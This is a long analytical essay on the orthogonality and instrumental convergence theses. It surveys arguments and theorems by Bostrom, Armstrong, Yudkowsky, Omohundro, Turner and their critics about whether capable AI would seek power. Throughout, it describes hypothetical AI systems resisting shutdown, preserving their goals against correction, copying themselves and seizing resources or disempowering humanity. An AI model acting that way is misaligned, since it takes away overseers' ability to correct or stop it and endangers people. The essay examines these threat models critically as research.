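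Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that produces such machines might push them all towards the same few goals. He answers that designers who suspected this would try hard to prevent it, since a machine with other goals would serve them badly. He also asks why accidents should narrow the range of goals when they could just as well widen it. Another argument involves an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. If someone connected it to a human-level AI with any goal, that AI could ask which action would best serve the goal, and the two together would amount to a superintelligence with that goal.

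Several of these arguments assume that people can make a superintelligence serve purposes it doesn't share. Armstrong even counts it against his opponents that they must believe such machines "simply cannot be controlled". Anyone who fears AI for that reason can't comfortably use these arguments. The argument about designers protecting their goals doesn't have this problem, but Armstrong admits that it is weaker against the possibility that a superintelligence can't have some kinds of goal than against the idea that all superintelligences end up with the same few goals.

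Armstrong says that his weakest form keeps "nearly all the relevant practical implications" of the full thesis. In the next paragraph, he says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they must work carefully to put good goals in. Both statements can be true, but only because the full thesis had few practical implications. The warning holds if even one disastrous goal is compatible with high intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the thesis at about this strength, saying that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals.

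The size of the space of goals matters even less because, as Armstrong says, particular teams will build the first AIs with particular methods and will probably aim at a narrow target. "Extremely little constraint" is also easy to misread as a claim about likelihood. A coin that lands heads 999 times in 1,000 can still land tails, but its result is very predictable. His arguments are about which goals are possible and give no reason to think that all goals are about equally likely.

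### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that, for any tractable goal, there could be an agent that pursues it. A goal is tractable if one could work out how to achieve it, which rules out making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

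He asks the reader to suppose that aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips each plan would yield and looking for better plans, and they would still remember to meet basic needs such as eating. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same factual questions, so it should be able to answer them as well as the paid humans can. The weak form of the thesis requires only that some such agent is possible, while the strong form also requires that the agent doesn't need a blind spot that keeps it from noticing how pointless paperclips are.

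The step most open to criticism is the one from being paid to make paperclips to wanting them. The humans stay on task because they want the money, whereas the agent has to keep wanting paperclips through every change it makes to itself. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if this were especially difficult for every goal except being nice. He expects otherwise by analogy with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he could foresee the murders. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become kind because it could foresee fewer paperclips. This gives the agent a motive to preserve its goal, but it might still not know how.

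Yudkowsky is more cautious about a popular argument from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. But similar reasoning suggests that some brilliant mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. He concedes that the argument supports at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis for someone who doubts it.

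Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, restates the strong form in terms of program length in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. On her reading, if a given level of intelligence takes *A* bits of code and a goal takes *B* bits, the strong form implies that an agent with both takes about *A* + *B* bits, plus a constant. If an agent needed a lot of extra code to maintain some goals, the strong form would be false for those goals. She adds that code length affects how statistically likely an agent is, but developers don't pick programs at random.

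The strong form is therefore a claim about which AI designs are possible. Yudkowsky writes that it leaves open whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice AI, and that some designs can't hold some goals. Someone could accept the strong form and still expect 99.9% of the AIs that people build to be harmless.

Yudkowsky values the thesis because it supports two further claims: that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI won't become nice by itself. The first claim requires the thesis to hold for the goal of being nice, while the second requires very little. In the comments under the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls Yudkowsky's 99% confidence far too high. If the thesis fails, he thinks it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. For example, systems that only want to spread their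 own influence might have an advantage, or a complicated goal might take more effort to apply. Such a failure would weaken the first claim but not the second.

Christiano doesn't think a small handicap would be catastrophic. In his toy model, two projects race and the productivity of each typically varies by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time.

### Whether training or selection favours some goals

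In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is almost never much harder to pursue a goal for its own sake than as a means to something else. They add that this has no bearing on how hard it is to create an AI with a given goal. Separately, they claim that complex, weird and unintended preferences are the only ones that are disproportionately easy to instil by gradient descent, the training method that adjusts an AI's internal numbers step by step until its outputs score well.

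Bostrom had expected simple goals to be easy to instil. He may have been thinking of engineers who specify a goal, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe a process that nobody fully directs. All three agree that the goals people want will be hard to instil but differ about what is easy, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't help decide who is right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that training can produce goals that go wrong in new situations, but finds no known case severe enough to support predictions of catastrophe.

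Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects training to favour human values. A language model learns to continue human text, and most authors write things their readers find morally acceptable. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", the model will continue with something like "morally wrong" rather than "a type of motor sport". Asked to design a paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material. Because it learns values along with knowledge, Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models.

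That conclusion goes too far, because a tendency towards human values is compatible with every version of the thesis described so far. Heylighen also grants that one model's answers to different prompts may seem to imply inconsistent values, so the same ability already goes with more than one set of apparent values. Training on human text is also only the first stage. Dung points out that developers then train commercial models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour they reward. This can make a system excellent at earning nearly any reward, even a meaningless one, as when game-playing AIs learned to go round in circles collecting points. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose rewards as freely when training the full range of a superintelligence's skills.

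Heylighen has a better argument against the strong form. An agent that judged everything by a single goal would have to consider every possible obstacle to it, from rust to nesting birds, which no computer could do. Humans and language models avoid this because their many learned values filter out most options in advance. But the people whom Yudkowsky's aliens pay wouldn't consider every obstacle either. They would rely on rules of thumb. A paperclip maximiser could do the same unless having those rules also meant having human values, and it is hard to see why a habit of checking for rust would bring any concern for people.

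Competition between agents might also favour some goals. lumpenspace (2026), in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that it would tend to lose. As its understanding of the world changed, it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms and keep its own improvements from altering the goal. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid much of this work. Another post with a similar argument, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. Neither argument implies a good outcome for humans, and lumpenspace says outright that the winners may not care whether people survive.

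lumpenspace also lists what would count against this view. One example is capable models that keep their training targets intact through major changes in how they understand the world. Another is agents with narrow goals that routinely beat intelligence-seekers in complex environments. This makes the essay more testable than most writing on the subject.

Its main weakness is that selection needs competitors. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) compares three environments. An agent far more powerful than everything around it has no need to change its goal to please others. One that faces a few powerful rivals might change its goal somewhat, so that they can trust its promises. An agent would abandon almost all of its original goal only if it had to compete with many equals and could barely survive. lumpenspace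 replies that even an agent with no rivals left would have to think hard to stay in control. But a paperclip maximiser would have good reason to think hard, since losing control would mean fewer paperclips.

The table below lists the versions of the thesis, followed by the two separate claims about which goals are easy to create.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it | What it implies about an AI that someone trains |
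|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's thesis (2012) | Nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal | Proof that high intelligence rules out a broad class of goals | Its intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals |
| Armstrong's restricted form (2013) | Highly intelligent agents can exist with nearly any goal that is feasible and doesn't refer to their intelligence | A broad class of such goals that no highly intelligent agent could have | The same warning, with no odds attached |
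| Armstrong's weakest form (2013) | High intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's possible goals | Evidence that every way of building a highly intelligent AI excludes many kinds of goal | Its developers must work to give it good goals |
| Yudkowsky's weak form | For any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it | A tractable goal that no possible agent could pursue | Very little, since its particular design may not allow the goal |
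| Yudkowsky's strong form | That agent needs no special complication or defect | A tractable goal that agents could keep only by being less capable | A bad goal need not make it less capable |
| Bostrom's remark on simple goals (2012) | Simple goals are easier to create than human-like values | A method that instils human-like values just as easily | Developers who take the easiest route may get a simple, inhuman goal |
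| Yudkowsky and Soares on training (2025) | Gradient descent favours complex, weird and unintended preferences | Gradient descent that reliably instils the intended preferences | It will probably want things that nobody intended |

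## How instrumental convergence was qualified and then proved in narrow cases

If high intelligence can go with almost any goal, a highly intelligent machine might have calculating pi as its only goal. That is no reason to fear it unless pursuing the goal would lead it to do something harmful. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to explain why it would. The thesis began in 2008 as a set of blunt predictions. Bostrom qualified it in 2012, and mathematicians and philosophers have since proved versions of it for agents in very simple artificial worlds.

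### Omohundro's drives

Stephen Omohundro made the argument in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a phrase that Bostrom quotes. In a ten-minute talk on the paper in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he used a chess-playing robot as his example. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

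Omohundro's reasoning starts from economics. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles and waste its money. Economists have a theorem that an agent is open to losses of this sort unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of its scores for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Omohundro expected a machine that could rewrite itself to look for all such weaknesses, not only the ones competitors exploit, and to remove any that were easy to fix. He expected it to end up with a clear goal and pursue it efficiently. The drives follow from that, because a chess robot that is switched off plays no more chess, one that is given a new goal may stop trying to play, and extra matter and energy help with almost any goal.

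In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced this to the point about the off switch: if you want to play good chess and can't play while you are off, you should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but people at some of his lectures had stood up and screamed.

The nephew was right, but the sentence is a much weaker claim than the one Omohundro made in his talk. It shows that the robot has a reason to stay on, but not how strong that reason is or what other goals the robot has. A robot whose only goal is to win its current game has no reason to stay on after the game ends. In the talk, Omohundro applied the argument to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and predicted what such systems will do, not only what they would have reason to do.

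Omohundro's talk also hedged its claims. He gave three exceptions, which he called "odd cases", to the rule that an AI will protect its goals. It might have a peculiar goal about its own goals, delete part of a goal that takes up too much storage, or acquire a real desire for revenge in order to deter attackers. The larger hedge is the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" in his definition of the drives. If a few lines of code could counteract a drive, any competent team would fix it as a bug, but if nobody knows how to do it, the definition is close to a forecast. Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, but for the other drives he asked only for very careful design.

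### Bostrom's two wordings

Bostrom accepted Omohundro's underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, file their tax returns because not filing would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want, but it would be odd to say they have a drive to file them.

His 2012 paper states the thesis twice within a few lines. The informal version is that some instrumental goals are likely to be pursued by "almost any intelligent agent". The formal version is that achieving these goals would help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. "Many" is much weaker than "almost any", since a million agents are many even if they are one in a billion. "Wide range" has the same problem, and Goertzel later complained about it. In the 2014 book, "many intelligent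 agents" became "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", which still gives no proportion.

The formal version also uses the word "implying" to move from what would be useful to an agent to what it is likely to pursue. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on what one would have to give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives.

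Bostrom's own exceptions illustrate this well. He discusses five aims and gives circumstances in which each would lose its appeal.

| Aim | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | The agent can copy itself or switch bodies, so no single copy matters much |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will pursue the goal only if it still has it | Changing the goal would win trust or affect others who care what its goals are; it has a wish about its own goals; or part of the goal costs too much to store |
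| Greater intelligence | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Improvement is expensive, good advice is available, or the agent benefits from ignorance |
| Better technology | It gets more of what it wants from the same materials | Development costs too much, the agent has no use for the result, or the technology could threaten its own stability |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any physical project | The agent can't acquire or use them cheaply, or equally powerful rivals already hold them |

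Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Omohundro had already given close equivalents of most of the exceptions for final goals, three in all, in his talk. Bostrom's main addition was the case in which others have preferences about the agent's goals. The academic version is tidier and more complete than the talk, but it's hardly more cautious on this point.

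### The unopposed machine

Bostrom hedges much less about a singleton, which here means a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition. It could send out a probe that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, and the copies could do the same. With roughly the resources needed to make one probe, the singleton could gradually colonise much of the observable universe. This removes many of the objections that expansion would take too many resources. Bostrom concludes that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would lead a singleton to seek unlimited resources.

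Even a modest goal might lead a machine to keep using more resources. A machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them in a minute, but it could never completely rule out a counting error. It could use more resources to check again and again. Each check would be less useful than the last, but if the machine had nothing else to do and using resources carried no penalty, it would have no reason to stop.

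At the end of the paper, Bostrom applies this to the machine that calculates pi. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. Once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". This claim doesn't need a "probably", because it covers only the case where the machine has come to expect that.

Bostrom narrowed the claim's scope far more than he reduced its strength. The narrower warning is useful to anyone who knows whether a machine will ever be unopposed, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely that is. For a superintelligence that isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals, Bostrom says the strategic questions are not fully understood and may lead to "important qualifications".

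### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both had links to MIRI, tried to state the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They wanted to answer people who thought a superintelligence would leave humans alone because it would have no interest in them or could find plenty of resources elsewhere.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and some actions use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the final states of the regions:

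*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ

If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, then *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Suppose humans live in that region.

Let *u* be the best score the agent can get in the other regions without resources from the human region. Suppose the agent could take resources from the human region, gain at least as many as it used to take them, and use them to score more than *u* elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes something from the human region, because a strategy that takes nothing scores at most *u* elsewhere and the agent gets no credit for leaving the human region alone.

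An agent that cares a little about humans may still take resources from their region. Suppose it can score 100 elsewhere without those resources and 130 with them, and that the difference between the best and worst states of the human region is worth 20 to it. It still takes something, because it can gain 30 elsewhere and lose at most 20 in the human region. If it could lose 50 there, the theorem would no longer guarantee that it takes anything.

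In the model, however, "taking something" covers any action that produces new resources, even putting up one solar panel in a desert. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a more alarming result from a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or ruined. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy, which ruins it, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the human region, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the human region except perhaps one. If it does care about the human region, it wants that region full of 1s too, so it sets bits to 1 or burns them until at most one 0 is left. In both cases, people who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s in their region would lose it.

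Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone Omohundro had already convinced. They also say that their agent is more or less omniscient, that real physics has no neat regions, and that the model deals only crudely with an agent that can be damaged or destroyed. But they conclude that under "a very general set of assumptions" rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. This conclusion is as bold as anything in Bostrom's paper and goes beyond the theorems, in which the agent takes some resources but not necessarily all of them.

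Benson-Tilsen and Soares's best contribution is to show what an optimist has to argue, which is that an agent would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. Pointing out that the asteroid belt has more energy than the Earth isn't enough, since the agent could use both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the optimist's claim is implausible, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or nearly three kilowatt-hours. That seems right for an agent that people could not resist. But human resistance would add to the agent's losses, and those could be very large while people can still switch it off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that such an agent would trade with humans for as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

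### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published form 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues ask what agents would do under many different goals. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that earn the most reward in the long run. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and at γ = 1 only the average reward over an endless future matters.

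They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, it is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. For a patient agent, a state that offers a choice between two such permanent states has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3.

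Suppose a patient agent is at a fork. The left path leads to one end state, which could stand for being switched off. The right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three end states. The four end-state rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The agent will go wherever the highest reward is. Each end state is equally likely to have it and three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 end states on the right, the probability would be 99/100. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it is equally likely to go either way if the junction's own reward comes from the same distribution.

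The theorem itself doesn't depend on independent draws. Suppose the left end state is worth 10 and the others are worth 1, 2 and 3. This agent goes left. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four end states, and 18 of them put the 10 somewhere on the right. Turner and colleagues count reassignments of this kind. They write the result as

P(right) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(left)

P(right) is the probability that going right is optimal. The subscript means that, for any starting distribution of rewards, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour right over left as left over right. This requires the options on the right to include a copy of those on the left, so that swapping some labels would turn the left-hand options into some of the right-hand ones. The two sets of end states must also be separate from the other places where the agent could settle.

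The result applies to shutdown because models often represent it as a single state that the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, letting a ghost catch the player leads straight to the "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of assigning rewards, even though most of them differ greatly from the game's usual scoring.

In some environments, seeking power is not usually optimal. Turner and colleagues construct one with two routes, one with a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3. When rewards are random, the less powerful route is optimal two-thirds of the time. The more powerful route offers an extra destination, but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the others. Before the paper reached its final form, Turner softened a broader statement in an online post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*,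 because one relationship he thought he had proved was "a bit tautological".

### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of the theorem's limits. It assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, but most real tasks involve hidden information, and learned behaviour is rarely optimal. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. They conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents, but the theorem does not model other agents.

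The largest gap is that the result describes possible reward functions rather than actual AI systems. The 3/4 in the example is a proportion of possible rewards, and it would be the probability that a particular machine avoids shutdown only if someone chose that machine's rewards at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their count of reshuffled rewards can't show whether this engineering claim is true.

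*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, removes the requirement that the agent be optimal. It covers "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that a change of settings, such as the reward function, can redirect from one set of outcomes to another. This brings the mathematics closer to real machines, which are never optimal but which people can often train for many purposes. The result still rests on a count of possible settings, though, and training might lead to some far more often than others.

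Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five challenges to theorems of this type. His newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on three. One is that Turner and colleagues argue mainly about the wrong step. Whether an AI would let people switch it off matters a great deal if it is already trying to disempower humanity. But an AI could want to stay on without planning to take over, and power as they define it could equally help an agent to save the whales or drink green tea.

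Thorstad's second challenge is a thought experiment in which the single "off" state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the fork example, replacing the one end state on the left with five would cut the probability of going right from 3/4 to 3/8.

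A defender could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger would be easy to remove. More naturally, the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all those sheep as much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states in the model is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. I think this is a serious problem for reading the theorem as a forecast. To solve it, a defender would need a principled way to decide which outcomes count as different.

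His remaining objection is that agents act on the values they have. The agent that assigns a reward of 10 to the left-hand end state will go left, and the 18 reshuffled versions of its rewards don't affect its choice. Those versions would matter if design mistakes amounted to random reshuffling, but nobody has shown that they do.

Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing power from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe requires many AIs to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. None of the theorems measures how far an agent with several goals would go to get power.

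### What random desires favour

Gallow tests the thesis by granting that a superintelligence, whom he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random, and asking what she would probably do. For every way the world could turn out, he draws a number for how much she likes it. The draws have the same average, are as likely to fall above it as below it, and are independent of one another. Given any two options, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

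Some biases appear when Sia has three or more options. If the draws also follow the same bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. This is because the value of a guaranteed outcome is a single draw, while the value of a gamble is an average of several draws, which is less often high enough to rank first. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

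Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she can choose between two prizes if she keeps them, but will certainly take the first prize if she changes them. She is then comparing the better of two outcomes with a single outcome. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three. For much the same reason, she favours choices that leave her more choices later, which agrees with the calculation for the fork.

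Gallow disagrees with Bostrom about what this bias implies. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Random desires tend to favour roulette because it leads to more possible choices, so a bias towards options is not always a bias towards survival. The example is contrived, since staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices, but it shows that the result depends on the situation. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

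Gallow's test also has a weakness. The draws are independent, so how much Sia values a world with a million paperclips has no bearing on how much she values a world with a million and one. Almost no random draw would resemble a desire for as many paperclips as possible. Resources are especially useful to agents with such desires, so the test may miss much of the reason for seeking them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that what matters is whether these aims would serve the goals future systems actually have, and that Gallow's negative results also rest on random sampling. They also report Salib's doubt about self-improvement, one of the five aims. Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor.

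*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. His wording suggests that it means making success more probable. The paper considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither supports the dangerous form of the thesis.

### Whether agents have reason to keep their goals

Gallow thought that keeping one's desires was the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject that item in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have. Someone who wants to run a marathon but won't train is irrational, while someone who stops wanting to run it and then stops training is not. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal to fail at, so Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that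 instrumental rationality doesn't require it to preserve its goals.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that the agent still has its old goal when it decides whether to change, so it will refuse for the same reason that Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill. The reply is weaker when goals change without such a decision, for instance through further training or gradual drift. It is also a prediction about how a particular kind of machine would behave. An AI could resist having its goals changed even if philosophers agreed that rationality did not require it to keep them.

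### How far the proofs reach

No theorem is needed to show that a chess robot has a reason to stay on if it wants only to win as many games as possible and can play only while it is on. Omohundro claimed more broadly that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would be like this unless its designers prevented it. One mathematical result holds for most reshufflings of the rewards in finite worlds. Another holds for every optimal strategy of an agent that gains more by taking resources than it loses by disturbing the people who live where those resources are. Neither result extends to almost every AI that people might build.

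The proofs also don't address the qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted", because they don't show how hard counteracting these incentives would be. Turner and colleagues count the rewards a careful designer would choose along with all the rest, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave open how to design a capable machine without the incentives. People who accept every theorem can therefore still feel safe or expect disaster, depending on whether they think that design problem is easy or nearly impossible.

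## The view that qualification made the case stronger

Defenders of the Oxford restatement don't mind that a reader can accept both theses and still feel safe. They think the theses had the more modest purpose of stopping people from assuming that a clever enough machine would become good by itself. Bostrom claims little more than this in the abstract of the 2012 paper, where he writes that together the theses "point to some potential dangers" in building a superintelligent agent.

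### What a possibility can refute

When Armstrong posted a draft of his orthogonality paper online, he explained in a note that he was arguing against the instinct that a very smart AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He was writing mainly for philosophers, not programmers, and said the paper would succeed if it made people who held this belief argue for it instead of treating it as the default.

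In the published version, Armstrong names two people who argued for something like it. András Kornai, in a paper for a 2012 conference on general AI in Oxford, started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's claim that all agents must, to be consistent, respect every other agent's rights to freedom and well-being. If Gewirth was right, a machine that acts on its own purposes must respect those rights too. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that certain moral systems are attractors, meaning that any AI that starts with a few mild constraints will tend to move towards them.

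A possibility claim is enough to answer the first kind of argument, because its conclusion is that an intelligent agent *necessarily* behaves morally. In the notation of logic, where □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly",

□(intelligent → moral) is false exactly when ◇(intelligent and not moral) is true.

One coherent example of a brilliant and immoral agent would refute Gewirth's argument, even if nobody ever builds such a machine, so the words "in principle" do not weaken Bostrom's thesis against it. A bolder claim, such as "most superintelligences will be immoral", would not refute the argument any more thoroughly and would give critics more to attack.

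Waser is harder to answer in this way. He could accept that an immoral superintelligence is possible and still expect actual ones to drift towards decency. Armstrong then has to rely on his argument that designers would resist such a drift. He also borrows a joke from an online commentator, who asked how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. The joke weakens Waser's position less than it seems to, because a chess computer never has to deal with hungry people.

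Fox and Shulman (2010) had already gone further in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They considered three ways intelligence might make a machine treat people well: the machine might find good behaviour useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient or unlikely unless somebody designed the machine for it. "Unlikely" is a claim about probability, so it bears on Waser's view as well as Kornai's.

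The orthogonality thesis has done well by Armstrong's test. Müller and Cannon, Heylighen and others who doubt that it applies to real machines now give detailed reasons for connecting intelligence with values. Armstrong doesn't deserve all the credit for this, because Kornai and Waser were already giving reasons.

### Premises that a critic can find

In 2010 Goertzel had to guess the premises of the Scary Idea before he could reject them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had a similar problem two years later when he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) gave his own impression of the institute's argument in six steps and listed three objections. He didn't think they made a tight case against the institute, because its arguments were "too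 vague for such a rebuttal to be possible".

Karnofsky first objected that even an AI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, even if the institute had a seemingly airtight argument that its design was safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

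Karnofsky's next objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it isn't designed to make the driver follow it. General AI could work in the same way, reporting the best action instead of carrying it out. Finally, he thought the scenario relied on a sudden jump to general AI that nobody had publicly argued for. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical. He had no tight argument for his figures either, but they at least showed readers what he believed.

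The objection about tools shows how explicit wording makes an assumption easier to find. People often referred Karnofsky to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, and there he found the exact sentence that assumes AI will be an agent. Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". A tool doesn't meet that definition, so Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to it. Karnofsky had found a real gap, although his expectation that general AI would normally be a tool now looks wrong, since companies sell AI agents that act for their users. Nobody could have found the gap so quickly in a position spread over years of blog posts and conversations.

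Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways that the institute had not addressed "in clear argumentative writing". According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became the most upvoted article on Less Wrong, the forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote.

Muehlhauser had been thinking about this since before he joined the staff in September 2011. In an online guide to academic publishing, he pointed out that the institute had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals after ten years of work. He also thought its private vocabulary hid confusions. For example, Yudkowsky had described someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said the person's "volition" was to take box B, and called the step from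 the mistaken choice to the informed one "extrapolating". But he used the same word for working out what people would want if they had grown up further and become more like the people they wished to be. Philosophers distinguish the two because the first corrects a belief about how to get the diamond, while the second may change whether the person wants it. An AI that did the second when its makers meant the first could act very differently from how they intended.

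He soon published the opposing case. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, he noted that journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise, that journals dislike novelty, and that website articles seemed to have had more influence. By 2012 he had dropped both positions and was defending the institute's new papers on practical grounds. He said that busy people use peer review to decide what to read, and that papers bring credibility and push their authors to write clearly. He admitted that he hadn't thought to list original research among the reasons, since almost all of it happened in conversation and on mailing lists. The academic form was therefore partly a way to reach new readers, and a hedge in one of these papers doesn't prove that its authors had become less worried.

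Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the institute, wrote its main restatement of the basics in 2012, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. It has three core claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow and produce vastly superhuman AI.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

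Muehlhauser and Helm made an equally conditional claim in another paper of the period. They wrote that if an AI became too powerful to stop and its goals differed from ours, the result "could be disastrous".

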